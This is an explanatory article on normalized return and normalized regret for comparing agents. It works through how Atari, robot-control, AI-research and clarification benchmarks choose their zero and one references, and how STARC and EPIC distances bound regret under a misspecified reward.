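# Normalized return and regret scores for comparing agents, and what they hide

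## What are normalized return and normalized regret?

Normalized return and normalized regret measure how well an agent performs a task, regardless of the units in which the task is scored. An agent is anything that makes a series of choices and receives numerical feedback on them, such as a program that plays video games, a warehouse robot, or a language model that must decide whether to ask its user another question. The feedback comes on unrelated scales. Scores in one video game stop at 100 points, while scores in another reach the hundreds of thousands. To compare agents over many tasks, evaluators choose two reference scores for each task, one to count as 0 and the other as 1, and convert the agent's score linearly to that scale. The converted score is the normalized return (or simply the normalized score), and normalized regret is 1 minus the normalized return.

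### A robot and two doors

The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward. In a simple example, a robot makes ten trips and goes through one of two doors on each trip. The left door always gives 1 point. The right door gives 4 points half of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2 points.

The points are the reward, and their total over the ten trips is the return. The robot's rule for choosing doors is its policy. It might toss a coin before each trip or always go right. Since the right door involves luck, the same policy produces different returns on different days, so evaluators care about the expected return, written J(π) for a policy π, or just J. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines return slightly more generally, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards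 count for less. With a factor of 1, as here, the return is the sum of the rewards.

Regret is the best attainable expected return minus the return the agent achieved. Always going right earns 20 points on average and nothing beats it. A robot that goes right on eight trips and left on two earns 18, so its regret is 2. (Theorists often add up regret over the whole period in which an agent is still learning. Here it belongs to one finished policy.)

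### Why raw scores do not average

On a single task, agents can be compared by their raw scores, so an agent with 18 points beats one with 15. The scores need to be converted once there is a second task.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned Atari 2600 games into a common test for agents and reported scores for several learning methods. One method, LSH, used a compressed code of the screen image, and another, RAM, read the console's memory directly. LSH averaged 987 points to RAM's 943 in the game Asterix, and 10 to RAM's 44 in Boxing. The mean over the two games is 498.5 for LSH and 493.5 for RAM, so LSH appears to be slightly better.

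That conclusion is hard to defend. LSH's lead of 44 points in Asterix is tiny, because a random agent scored 288 and a planning program that could simulate the game ahead of time scored 290,700. RAM's lead of 34 points in Boxing is about a third of the maximum, since a match ends at 100. Points in the two games are therefore not comparable. If the makers of Asterix had made every score a tenth as large, the two agents would have scored 98.7 and 94.3 with the same play. The means would then be 54.35 for LSH and 69.15 for RAM, putting RAM well ahead.

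### The two formulas

Let L be the lower reference, the raw score that an evaluator maps to 0, and U the upper reference, the raw score mapped to 1. The difference U − L is the reference range. Then

normalized score: z = (J − L) / (U − L)

normalized regret: (U − J) / (U − L)

The two numerators add up to U − L, so normalized return and normalized regret add up to 1, and either can be computed from the other. Strictly, normalized regret measures regret only if U is the optimum.

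For the robot, take the coin-tossing policy as L (15 points) and the best policy as U (20 points). The reference range is 5.

| Policy | Expected return J | Regret | Normalized score | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right on eight trips of ten | 18 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss | 15 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Always left | 10 | 10 | −1 | 2 |

The formulas don't limit scores to between 0 and 1. A policy worse than the lower reference, as in the bottom row, has a negative normalized score and a normalized regret above 1.

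The same conversion fixes the Atari comparison. If L is the random agent's score in each game and U is the best score among the five learning methods, LSH scores 1 in Asterix and 0.24 in Boxing, for a mean of 0.62. RAM scores 0.94 and 1, for a mean of 0.97. Counting Asterix points in tenths no longer changes these results.

The formulas require U to be larger than L, but real data can violate this. The beginner Bellemare and colleagues recruited as a human comparison scored −2 in Boxing, one point below the random agent. With that beginner as U, the range would be −1, and RAM's good score of 44 would become −45. If U and L are the returns of the best and worst policies and they are equal, every policy earns the same return, so no choice of policy loses any. *STARC* (2023), a study of how to measure differences between reward functions, handles this case by replacing the zero in the denominator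 with 1, which makes the regret 0.

### What survives a change of scale

Suppose that every return in a task, the references included, changes from J to aJ + b, where a is positive. The new normalized score is

[(aJ + b) − (aL + b)] / [(aU + b) − (aL + b)] = a(J − L) / a(U − L) = z

and normalized regret, which is 1 − z, does not change either. That is the whole proof: the subtractions remove b and the division removes a. It does assume that the references move along with everything else. An evaluator who rescales a game and goes on using last year's human score gets no such protection.

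Two simpler measures fail this test. One is plain regret. The other is relative regret, (V* − V)/V*, where V* is the expected return of the optimal policy and V that of the agent. It is the share of the optimal score that the agent failed to collect, which sounds like just what an evaluator would want. Here is the robot that goes right on eight trips, under three changes of scale:

| Change to every return | Agent | Optimum | Coin toss | Plain regret | Relative regret | Normalized regret |
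|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 20 | 15 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Multiply by 10 | 180 | 200 | 150 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Add 10 | 28 | 30 | 25 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| Subtract 30 | −12 | −10 | −15 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.4 |

Multiplying the reward by 10 also multiplies plain regret by 10. Relative regret stays the same because the factor cancels, but a shift does change it, because b cancels in the numerator and stays in the denominator. Adding one point per trip makes the robot look a third less wasteful. Subtracting three points per trip makes its share of loss negative, which has no sensible interpretation, and if a shift brought the optimum to exactly 0, relative regret would be undefined. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, raises both objections before proposing a normalized measure that uses the worst possible policy as the lower reference.

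The failure under a shift has the same cause as the oddity of calling 20 °C "twice as warm" as 10 °C. Such ratios are meaningful only if the scale's zero is not arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* make this point about utilities: ratios of distances from a zero option are meaningful if there are separate grounds for treating that option as a privileged zero. *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (2025) has such grounds when it divides by the optimal value in its definition of regret, because the quantity is the error of a statistical estimate, for which zero has an obvious meaning. Game points and hand-written reward functions seldom have a comparably meaningful zero.

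### Why anyone should want this

A measure of performance should not change when every return J becomes aJ + b, with a positive, because this changes only the scale of the reward and not which policies it favours. If policy A has a higher expected return than policy B, it still does after the change, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Someone who knows only that ranking therefore cannot tell whether reward is measured in points or tenths of points, or whether the same bonus has been added to every return. The idea is older than reinforcement learning. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if to maximize the expected value of some numerical utility, and that these preferences determine the utility only up to a positive factor and an added constant.

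Other transformations can change which choices are best. If we replace each trip's reward with its square root, the left door still gives 1 and the right door now gives 2 half of the time, so both doors give the same reward on average. Larger rewards are still larger after the transformation, but the robot no longer has a reason to prefer the right door. Normalized scores change under this transformation, as they should.

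The proof is about shifts in returns, but designers edit rewards. Adding a constant c to every reward shifts every return equally if all policies collect the same number of rewards. The robot always makes ten trips, so its returns all rise by 10c. But the length of a task often varies, as Murphy notes with the example of a conversation with a chatbot, and it can depend on what the agent does. If the robot could stop at any time and each trip earned 3 points less, going right would lose one point on average, going left would lose two, and the best policy would be to stay at home. Normalization should not hide this edit, because it changes the task.

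By contrast, some edits that look messy only shift every policy's return by the same amount. Designers often add hints to a reward function, such as a small reward for getting closer to a goal. In potential-based shaping, they assign each situation a number, its potential, and add the (discounted) change in potential to each reward. Over a full run, the intermediate terms cancel. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the remainder is the same constant for every policy that begins in the same situation, provided that in tasks with an end the final potential does not depend on the agent's actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that the order of the policies does not change, since all their values shift by the same amount. Their normalized scores also stay the same if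 the start is fixed and the references are computed under the same shaped reward.

Theorists also normalize so that one bound can cover any bounded utility. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) proves a regret bound for utilities between 0 and 1, and calls this a standard normalization because any bounded utility fits after subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range. The normalized gap to the optimum is the original gap divided by the range, so multiplying the bound by the range gives a bound in the original units.

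### When nobody knows the optimum

Simple arithmetic is enough to find the best policy for the two doors. A computer can find it for somewhat larger tasks, as long as the number of situations is finite and manageable. In *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, Conserva and Rauber (2022) built a test suite of such tasks in which software calculates expected regret exactly, and they normalized the results so that they could compare tasks. Computing the best policy isn't feasible for most tasks that evaluators care about, and nobody has done it for Asterix, for example.

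The usual way out is to let the best known score stand in for the optimum, and then the word "regret" no longer carries its guarantee. True regret cannot be negative, since nothing beats the best. Regret against a stand-in can be. Take Asterix again, with the random agent's 288 points as L and the best learning method's 987 as U, and put the planning program's 290,700 points through the formulas. Its normalized score is about 415 and its normalized regret about −414. There is nothing wrong with the arithmetic. U was never the optimum, and the size of the number says more about how low the stand-in was than about how well the program played. (The planner also had the unfair advantage of a perfect simulator, which is a reason to ask whose score should serve as U in the first place.)

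Luck can have a similar but milder effect even when U is exact. A robot that always goes right will occasionally be rewarded on six trips out of ten. It then collects 24 points, for a normalized score of 1.8. Evaluators average over many runs to reduce the effect of luck. Bellemare and colleagues used 500 evaluation games in each of 30 trials.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stand-in for the best possible score in RegretBench, which tests whether language models ask useful questions when a request is ambiguous. No one can calculate the best possible conversation, so the upper reference is a planning program that works with a fixed menu of possible questions and replies. The lower reference is the best answer available without asking anything. Ta and colleagues call the result benchmark-relative and do not claim an optimum over all possible dialogue.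 K2Think V2 picked the right interpretation in 74% of runs but incurred large penalties in long dialogues, which gave it a normalized regret of 8.75, far worse than not asking at all.

Averaging normalized regret can rank two agents differently from averaging plain regret. In their results, GPT 4.1 has slightly lower plain regret than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.337 against 0.340) but slightly higher normalized regret (0.582 against 0.563). Dividing by the range never changes the order of two agents within one task. But the benchmark divides the regret on each request by what clarification could gain on that request before averaging, so a given loss counts more where there was little to gain.

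### Two choices

Every normalized score depends on someone's choice of what counts as 0 and what counts as 1. The robot that goes right on eight trips earns 18 points on average regardless of that choice, but its normalized score changes. It scores 0.6 if the coin toss is 0 and the optimum is 1, and 0.8 if the always-left policy is 0 instead. If the coin toss is 0 and a human who averages 17 points is 1, it scores 1.5.

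## Which scores do evaluators use as zero and one?

Evaluators most often set 0 to the score of an agent that acts at random. They agree much less about 1, for which they have used human players, older learning programs, pass marks set by a benchmark's designers, leaderboard winners, and the best agent in the comparison. A score of 1 can therefore mean anything from doing as well as an agent that holds down one button to doing as well as possible.

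### Three early schemes for Atari

Bellemare and colleagues tried three ways of normalizing their Atari results. All three use the formula (score − L) / (U − L), with separate values of L and U for each game.

In random normalization, L is 0 points and U is the absolute value of the random agent's average score, so the formula reduces to

score / |random agent's score|

A random agent scores 1 if its average is positive and −1 if it is negative, not 0 as the name suggests. In Asterix, LSH earns 987 points and the random agent earns 288, so LSH's normalized score is 3.4, or 3.4 times what random play earns. Like relative regret, this ratio of raw scores changes when every score shifts by a constant. It is also unreliable when random play earns almost nothing. In Freeway, the random agent's average is close to 0, so learning agents with 10 to 20 points get normalized scores in the thousands.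 In Zaxxon, the random agent's recorded average is 0, so the normalized score is undefined.

Baseline normalization takes both references from a set of 37 agents that learn nothing. One acts at random. Eighteen hold a single joystick action for the whole game, one agent for each action the console allows, and another eighteen do the same 95% of the time and act at random otherwise. The formula is

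(score − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

A score above 1 means that the agent beats all of these baselines, which is a modest sign of learning. Learning agents scored above 1 in 40 of 55 games. In Tennis, the best performer was a baseline that did nothing, because an agent that doesn't play loses no points.

Inter-algorithm normalization uses the agents under comparison as their own references:

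(score − worst agent) / (best agent − worst agent)

In every game the best agent gets 1 and the worst gets 0. With only two agents, the score records who won and nothing else. Since no score can leave the range from 0 to 1, no single game can swamp an average. But a 1 may be a poor performance. BASS, a method that encodes the colours on the screen, scored 1 in Venture, where none of the five learning methods came anywhere near a human. Bellemare and colleagues therefore recommended these scores only as a complement to others. (They also change whenever a competitor joins or leaves.)

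### Human players as the upper reference

Bellemare and colleagues considered adding human scores to the baseline set, but warned that people often play without trying to maximize their score, and that they bring knowledge to a game that a general-purpose program lacks. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made a human the upper reference all the same. They compared DQN, a program that learned Atari games from the screen image, with a professional games tester:

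human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, the random agent averaged 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, which gives DQN a human-normalized score of 13.3. Mnih and colleagues multiplied this by 100 and reported 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQN and the random agent both scored 0 points, so DQN's normalized score is also 0. Human-normalized scores became the usual way to report Atari results. ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark of puzzle games, also compares agents with humans, but counts actions instead of points.

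The mean of DQN's two scores is 6.6, which looks superhuman, although DQN learned nothing useful in one of the two games. A capped score prevents this:

capped score = min(1, human-normalized score)

With scores capped at 1, Breakout counts as 1 and the mean is 0.5. An agent can reach a capped mean of 1 only by matching or beating the human in every game. Some evaluators also raise negative scores to 0, so that one very low score cannot pull down the mean without limit.

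The same raw score can give very different normalized scores under these schemes. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the random agent averaged 108 points, the best of the 37 baselines 451, and the beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues recruited 156. The last column uses that beginner as the human reference, and its numbers would be much lower if it used a professional tester instead.

| Method | Points | Random-normalized | Baseline set | Inter-algorithm | Human-normalized |
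|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASS | 665 | 6.2 | above 1 | 1 | 11.6 |
| LSH | 509 | 4.7 | above 1 | 0.36 | 8.4 |
| DISCO | 422 | 3.9 | below 1 | 0 | 6.5 |

DISCO, which tries to detect objects on the screen, scored almost four times as much as random play, and its lead over random play was 6.5 times the beginner's. But it scored the lowest of the five learning methods, and lower than an agent that presses the same button 95% of the time. An evaluator who publishes only one column of scores gives readers only one of these comparisons.

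Research groups often copy reference scores from earlier papers instead of measuring them again. *ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a new training method on 40 Atari games and took the random and human scores for 37 of them from Mnih and colleagues. The scores for the other three, Air Raid, Carnival and Elevator Action, came from *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (Vieillard and colleagues, 2020), which lists human scores of 3,000, 4,000 and 3,000 points. These round numbers look more like estimates than averages of actual play, but each of the three games counts as much in the mean as any other.

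### Experts and pass marks in robot control

Nobody has a natural human score for making a simulated dog trot. Benchmarks for simulated robots usually replace the human with an expert, which is normally another program:

expert-normalized score = (agent − random) / (expert − random)

*D4RL* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for agents that learn from recorded data, uses this formula and multiplies the result by 100. A score of 0 always corresponds to a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, but the reference for 100 depends on the task. For simulated walking and running it is a trained agent, for simple mazes it is the hand-written controller that collected the data, and for driving and kitchen tasks it is an estimate of the highest possible score. A 90 on a kitchen task is therefore a stronger result than a 90 on a running task, where an agent trained with a better method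 can score well above 100.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Their expert is TD3, a learning algorithm from 2018. They took TD3's scores from Weng and colleagues (2022), who published them with the software library *Tianshou*, and most of the random scores from *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025). For the task Swimmer they set the random score to 0, reasoning that random play achieves almost nothing there. Their method's median score was 1.01, so on a typical task it did about as well as TD3 did for Weng and colleagues. That comparison is useful, but it gives little indication of how much better an agent could do.

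The designers of HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, specified a score for each task that counts as success. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which introduces a planning method for such robots, uses these thresholds as the upper reference:

threshold-normalized score = (return − random) / (success threshold − random)

For walking, random movement earns 2.5 points and the threshold for success is 700. The new method reached 924, a normalized score of 1.32. Scores can exceed 1 because an agent can keep improving after it reaches the threshold. Subtracting the random score makes little difference for walking but a lot for crawling, where random movement already earns 279 of the 800 points that count as success. The new method's 648 points for crawling give a normalized score of 0.71, whereas dividing by 800 would give 0.81.

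The same paper follows another convention for DMControl, a second set of robot tasks:

return / 1000

Returns in DMControl cannot exceed 1,000, so the normalized score cannot exceed 1. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* justifies the simpler formula by noting that subtracting a random score is not standard practice for this benchmark, and that the formula keeps the two benchmarks on a comparable scale. The scores do fall in a similar range, but 0.9 means 90% of the maximum reward in DMControl and 90% of the way from the score for random movement to the passing score in the other benchmark.

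Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use one formula for both benchmarks and for a third, OpenAI Gym. They describe the upper reference as the score of an optimal policy "as defined in previous works", but only DMControl's 1,000 points are a true upper limit. For HumanoidBench, they use the success thresholds, including the 700 for walking, which an agent can exceed by a third. For Gym, they use numbers such as 3,942 for the task Ant. These are probably average TD3 scores, because Nauman and colleagues follow the procedure of Lee and colleagues, who used TD3 as their expert according to Zhang and colleagues.

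Copying also lets errors spread. For a task in which the humanoid must reach for a point, Nauman and colleagues list a random score of −5,024, while *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* lists −50.024. The random scores for the other tasks the papers share are identical to three decimal places, so one of these two numbers may well be a misprint. With the threshold of 12,000 used in both papers, an agent with 5,115 points would score 0.60 using the first value and 0.43 using the second. A reader who saw only the normalized scores could not notice the discrepancy.

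Evaluators must also decide which raw score to put into the formula. Zhang and colleagues average over the last 2% of training. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* reports the best evaluation from each training run, averaged over runs. Returns fluctuate during training, so the best of many evaluations is usually higher than a typical one. Two groups with identical agents and references could therefore publish different normalized scores.

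### Regret at every step

The schemes so far mostly grade an agent after training. In their suite of small, exactly solvable tasks, Conserva and Rauber instead count what an agent loses while it learns. With U as the optimal policy's average reward per step, L as a lower reference, and Jₜ as the agent's expected reward at step t out of T, a per-step normalized regret has the form

(1/T) × the sum over all steps of (U − Jₜ) / (U − L)

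Suppose the robot with two doors tosses a coin on its first 100 trips, learns that the right door is better, and goes right on the next 900. Its final policy is optimal and has a normalized regret of 0. If coin tossing is the lower reference, the per-step regret is 1 for each of the first 100 trips and 0 for the rest, which averages 0.1. A robot that needed 500 of the 1,000 trips to learn this would average 0.5. Agents that learn faster therefore have lower per-step regret, which makes the measure suitable for an agent that has to learn on the job. Learning speed matters less if the agent trains in a simulator where mistakes do no harm.

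Conserva and Rauber ran each agent for 500,000 steps. In their small tasks, agents had ten minutes to learn and then had to continue with the best policy they had found. This limit affected PSRL, an algorithm that repeatedly draws a plausible model of the task and acts on it. PSRL averaged 0.35 in one group of tasks with fixed-length episodes, but a weaker 0.69 in the corresponding group without episodes. Conserva and Rauber attribute the weaker result to PSRL's heavy computation, because it often ran out of time before completing a quarter of the steps. The 0.69 therefore reflects the speed of PSRL's code as well as the quality of its decisions and the speed of its learning, and a faster computer would probably have lowered it.

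### AI research tasks

Random play is not a useful lower reference when the task is to improve a computer program, because random edits would only break it. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RE-Bench*, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from the evaluation organization METR, gave every participant a working but mediocre starting solution. They also prepared a strong reference solution for each task:

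RE-Bench score = (agent − starting solution) / (reference solution − starting solution)

An agent that changes nothing scores 0, one that matches the reference solution scores 1, and better solutions score above 1. Human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, of which 82% got a non-zero score and 24% matched or beat the reference. These results give readers a good idea of how hard it is to reach 1, which few of the other schemes do.

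For some of these tasks, the goal is a shorter running time, and Wijk and colleagues score the logarithm of the time. Suppose the starting program takes 100 seconds, the reference 40 and the agent's version 55. On the raw times the agent scores (55 − 100) / (40 − 100) = 0.75. (U is smaller than L because shorter is better, but the formula still works because both differences change sign.) On the logarithms it scores 0.65. Taking logarithms makes each halving of the time count equally, so a second saved counts for more when the program is already fast. Changing L and U alone could not undo this, because the logarithm changes the spacing of the raw scores before normalization.

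Researchers who train a strong model on a weak model's answers use a similar scale, where 0 is the weak model's performance and 1 is the strong model's best performance. They call the resulting score "performance gap recovered".

Another option is to use tasks that people have already competed on. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, built a benchmark of 18 tasks, largely from past competitions, to test whether AI agents can innovate. They report

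ratio = (agent − best known score) / best known score

Here 0 is the best known solution, a positive number is a new record, and −1 corresponds to a raw score of 0. This is negative relative regret, measured against a record instead of an optimum, so it also depends on where the raw scale starts. Zhang and colleagues also list the lowest score on each leaderboard, which shows how much this starting point matters. The table below gives the results of one agent, MLAB, in a drug-discovery task (Belka) and a product-recommendation task (NPR). The last column treats the lowest leaderboard score as 0 and the highest as 1.

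| Task | Lowest entry | Highest entry | Agent | Ratio | Normalized between entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belka | 1.26 | 30.62 | 11.60 | −0.62 | 0.35 |
| NPR | 29.53 | 41.21 | 24.11 | −0.42 | −0.46 |

By the ratio, the agent did better in product recommendation. Yet there it finished below the worst entry on the leaderboard, while in drug discovery it got about a third of the way from the worst entry to the best. Even weak entrants in product recommendation scored close to 30, so a ratio of −0.42 is a much worse result than it looks. (The last column has its own weakness, since the lowest entry depends on who happened to enter.)

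Agents in InnoGym often fail to submit anything valid, which leaves no raw score to normalize. Zhang and colleagues leave these tasks out of their main averages but score them −1 in a supplementary analysis. In the main averages, the agent AIDE scores −0.64 and the agent CodeAct −0.69. Counting failures lowers AIDE to −0.82 and CodeAct to −0.81. AIDE drops further because it failed five of the ten tasks, while CodeAct failed four. AIDE's lead therefore depended on leaving out failures, although the remaining gap of 0.01 is far too small to rank the two.

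Some of the source competitions, such as the ROADEF optimization challenge, scored each team relative to the other entrants. Adding an AI agent years later would change those scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore converted the results to absolute scores and checked that these agreed closely with the original rankings.

### The schemes side by side

The bounds in the table are those that the formula or the raw score guarantees. The D4RL row leaves out the multiplication by 100.

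| Scheme | What counts as 0 | What counts as 1 | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-normalized | 0 points | Absolute value of the random agent's score | None |
| Baseline set | Worst of 37 simple agents | Best of 37 simple agents | None |
| Inter-algorithm | Worst agent in the comparison | Best agent in the comparison | 0 to 1 |
| Human-normalized | Random agent | Human player | None |
| Capped human-normalized | Random agent | Human player or better | At most 1, sometimes at least 0 |
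| D4RL | Random agent | Trained agent, hand-written controller or estimated maximum | None |
| Expert-normalized, MuJoCo | Random agent | TD3 | None |
| HumanoidBench | Random agent | Designers' success threshold | None |
| DMControl | Return of 0 | Return of 1,000 | 0 to 1 |
| Per-step normalized regret | Optimal play at every step | Play at the level of the lower reference throughout | At least 0 |
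| RE-Bench | Starting solution | Reference solution | No upper bound |
| InnoGym ratio | Best known score | Twice the best known score | At least −1 if raw scores cannot be negative |

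## Why do theorists divide regret by the gap between the best and worst policy?

Theorists divide regret by the gap between the best and worst policy because that gap is the largest possible regret. The result ranges from 0 to 1 whatever the units of reward, and it does not depend on which humans or programs an evaluator picked as references. Theorists use it mainly in reward learning, to work out how much return an agent could lose if it pursues a slightly wrong goal.

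### A robot with the wrong reward

For many tasks, nobody can write down a reward function (the rule that assigns points to what an agent does) that captures everything people want, so researchers often train a program to infer one from people's choices or demonstrations. Here, R1 is the true reward function, R2 is the inferred one, and J1 and J2 are the expected returns under R1 and R2.

Suppose the robot now has three doors. On each trip, R1 gives 1 point on average for the left door, 0 for the middle and 2 for the right. R2 gives 50, 0 and 40 for the same doors. A robot that optimizes R2 goes left on all ten trips, which earns 10 points under R1. The best policy under R1 always goes right and earns 20, and the worst always takes the middle door and earns 0. The robot's regret is 10 and the range is 20, so its normalized regret is 0.5.

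Researchers can find this number by training an agent on R2 and scoring it with R1. *STARC* argues that this takes a lot of computation, and that a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward function. This method also doesn't help prove theorems. A distance calculated directly from R1 and R2 would avoid these problems if a small distance guaranteed a small loss.

Comparing the numbers in the two functions directly gives no such guarantee. R1 and 25 × R1 rank policies in the same order, even though their values are far apart. If we divide all of R1's rewards by a million, the result is numerically almost identical to its negative, but the two rank policies in opposite orders.

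### Standardize, then measure

STARC stands for "standardised reward comparison", a family of distances that all use the same three steps.

The first step removes differences that never affect the order of policies. One is potential-based shaping, a kind of hint that shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Another is how an action's reward is spread over its possible outcomes. The original right door gave 4 points half the time, but a function that gave 2 points every time would favour the same policies. Value-adjusted levelling (VAL) removes both. It picks a fixed policy, such as acting at random, and replaces each reward with the expected gain from taking that action once before returning to the fixed policy. For the robot, this amounts to subtracting the average over the three doors.

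The second step removes differences of scale by dividing the function by a norm, which is a measure of its size. The L2 norm, for example, is the square root of the sum of the squared rewards. The third step measures the distance between the two standardized functions.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| R1 minus its average | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| R1 after division | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
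| R2 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| R2 minus its average | 20 | −30 | 10 |
| R2 after division | 0.53 | −0.80 | 0.27 |

The L2 distance between the two standardized functions is 0.70. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* halves this distance so that it always lies between 0 and 1, which gives 0.35 here. A distance of 0 means that the two functions rank all policies identically, and R1 and −R1 are at distance 1.

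### Where the range comes in

A distance d is called sound if there is a positive constant U (not an upper reference here) such that, whenever J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1),

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2)

Suppose someone who trusts R2 switches from policy π1 to a policy π2 that R2 rates at least as highly. The true loss, as a share of the range, is then at most U times the distance. This bound holds for every such switch, even between two mediocre policies. In the three-door example, the worst switch is from always going right to going left on eight trips and through the middle on two. Both policies earn 400 points under R2, but the true return falls from 20 to 8, a normalized loss of 0.6. Since the distance is 0.35, U must be at least 1.7.

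A bound that used only d could not hold for plain regret, because regret grows with the scale of R1 and d does not. The right-hand side also needs a quantity that grows with that scale, and the gap between the best and worst policy does.

The proof of soundness shows why the range is a natural choice. Suppose that, after standardization, every policy's returns under the two functions differ by at most e. If R2 rates π2 at least as highly as π1, then

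J1(π1) ≤ J2(π1) + e ≤ J2(π2) + e ≤ J1(π2) + 2e

so the switch loses at most 2e, and a small d keeps e small. Multiplying by the norm from the second step converts this loss back to the original units. The proof can then replace that norm with the range, because max J − min J is itself a norm on functions that have been through the first step, and any two norms agree up to a constant factor when the numbers of situations and actions are finite. (On raw reward functions the range is not a norm. A reward of 5 for everything has a range of 0 without being zero.)

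*STARC* proves that every distance in its family is sound, but it does not guarantee that U is small. One factor in the proof is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 20 when γ = 0.95. If U were 20, a distance of 0.05 would guarantee only that the normalized loss is at most 1, which is true of any two policies.

Soundness alone is also too easy to achieve. A distance that is 1 for any two different functions is sound with U = 1, since no normalized loss exceeds 1, but it would treat R1 and 2 × R1 as completely different. Completeness rules this out. It requires a positive constant C such that, for any R1 and R2, some switch that R2 approves of loses at least

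C · (max J1 − min J1) · d(R1, R2)

STARC distances are complete as well as sound, so a large distance means that a large loss is possible. Any other distance with both properties agrees with them up to constant factors.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, applied a STARC distance to programs that infer a person's goals from behaviour. These programs assume a rule for how people act on their goals, for instance that they act optimally apart from some noise. Skalse and Abate proved that a very slight error in this rule can put the inferred reward function far from the true one. Because the distance is complete, trusting the inferred function could lead to high regret under the true one.

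### The case against dividing by the size of the reward function

An earlier distance, EPIC, came with a different bound. Gleave and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove potential-based shaping from both functions and then calculate how strongly the results correlate. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation. They proved that it limits the regret of optimal policies. *STARC*, of which Gleave is a co-author, extends their result to all pairs of policies:

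J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U · L2(R1) · EPIC(R1, R2)

The bound uses the L2 norm of R1 instead of the range. Like the range, the norm grows with the scale of R1, so the bound holds, but the norm can stay large while the range shrinks almost to zero.

The original two doors provide an example. A reward function assigns points to every combination of situation, action and next situation, including impossible ones such as entering the left door and coming out of the right one. Suppose two functions both give 100 points for this impossible event, but one otherwise gives 0.01 points for the right door and nothing for the left, and the other does the reverse. EPIC ignores which events are possible, so it rates the functions as almost identical. But a robot that optimizes the wrong one goes through the wrong door every time. Over ten trips it loses 0.1 points, which is tiny compared with a norm of about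 100 but is everything the robot could have gained, so its normalized regret is 1.

The general proof works the same way. It shrinks two opposite reward functions towards zero and adds the same large component to both, chosen not to affect the order of policies. The normalized regret stays at 1 while the EPIC distance approaches 0, so EPIC is not sound.

EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose that only the right door leads to a reward, and that R1 gives 1 point for finding a green prize behind it and 0.01 for a red one, while R2 does the reverse. Going right more often is better under both functions, so optimizing R2 instead of R1 causes no regret, but the EPIC distance between them is still above 0.

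EPIC's defenders can reply that ignoring which events are possible is useful. Gleave and colleagues' bound holds even when the rules of the environment change. In a different building, the robot might enter on the left and come out on the right, and the shared 100 points would then matter a lot. *STARC* answers that researchers can calculate the distance for the environment where they plan to use the agent. That is a good answer if they know which environment it will be.

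In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues proposed a compromise, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which accounts for the environment's rules but comes without a regret bound. Impossible moves can still affect it. *STARC* gives the example of an agent that moves around three places in a fixed cycle whatever it does. Two reward functions that give 0 for every possible move and differ only on impossible ones can have a positive DARD distance, even though all policies are equally good under each function.

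### How well do the distances predict regret?

*STARC* also reports a test on 192 randomly generated problems, each with 32 situations and 4 actions. Random reward functions tend to have little in common, so the experimenters took pairs of them and moved from one to the other in 16 steps to include similar functions too. For each of the resulting 49,152 comparisons, they found the best policy under each function, calculated its normalized regret under the other, and averaged the two results.

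The table gives the correlation between distance and regret. Each row uses a different first step in the calculation. The "best" and "worst" columns cover all tested combinations of norms for the second and third steps, and the last column gives the correlation without the division.

| First step | L2 norm for both | Best norms | Worst norms | L2 distance without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 | 0.304 |
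| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 | 0.122 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 | 0.125 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 | 0.146 |

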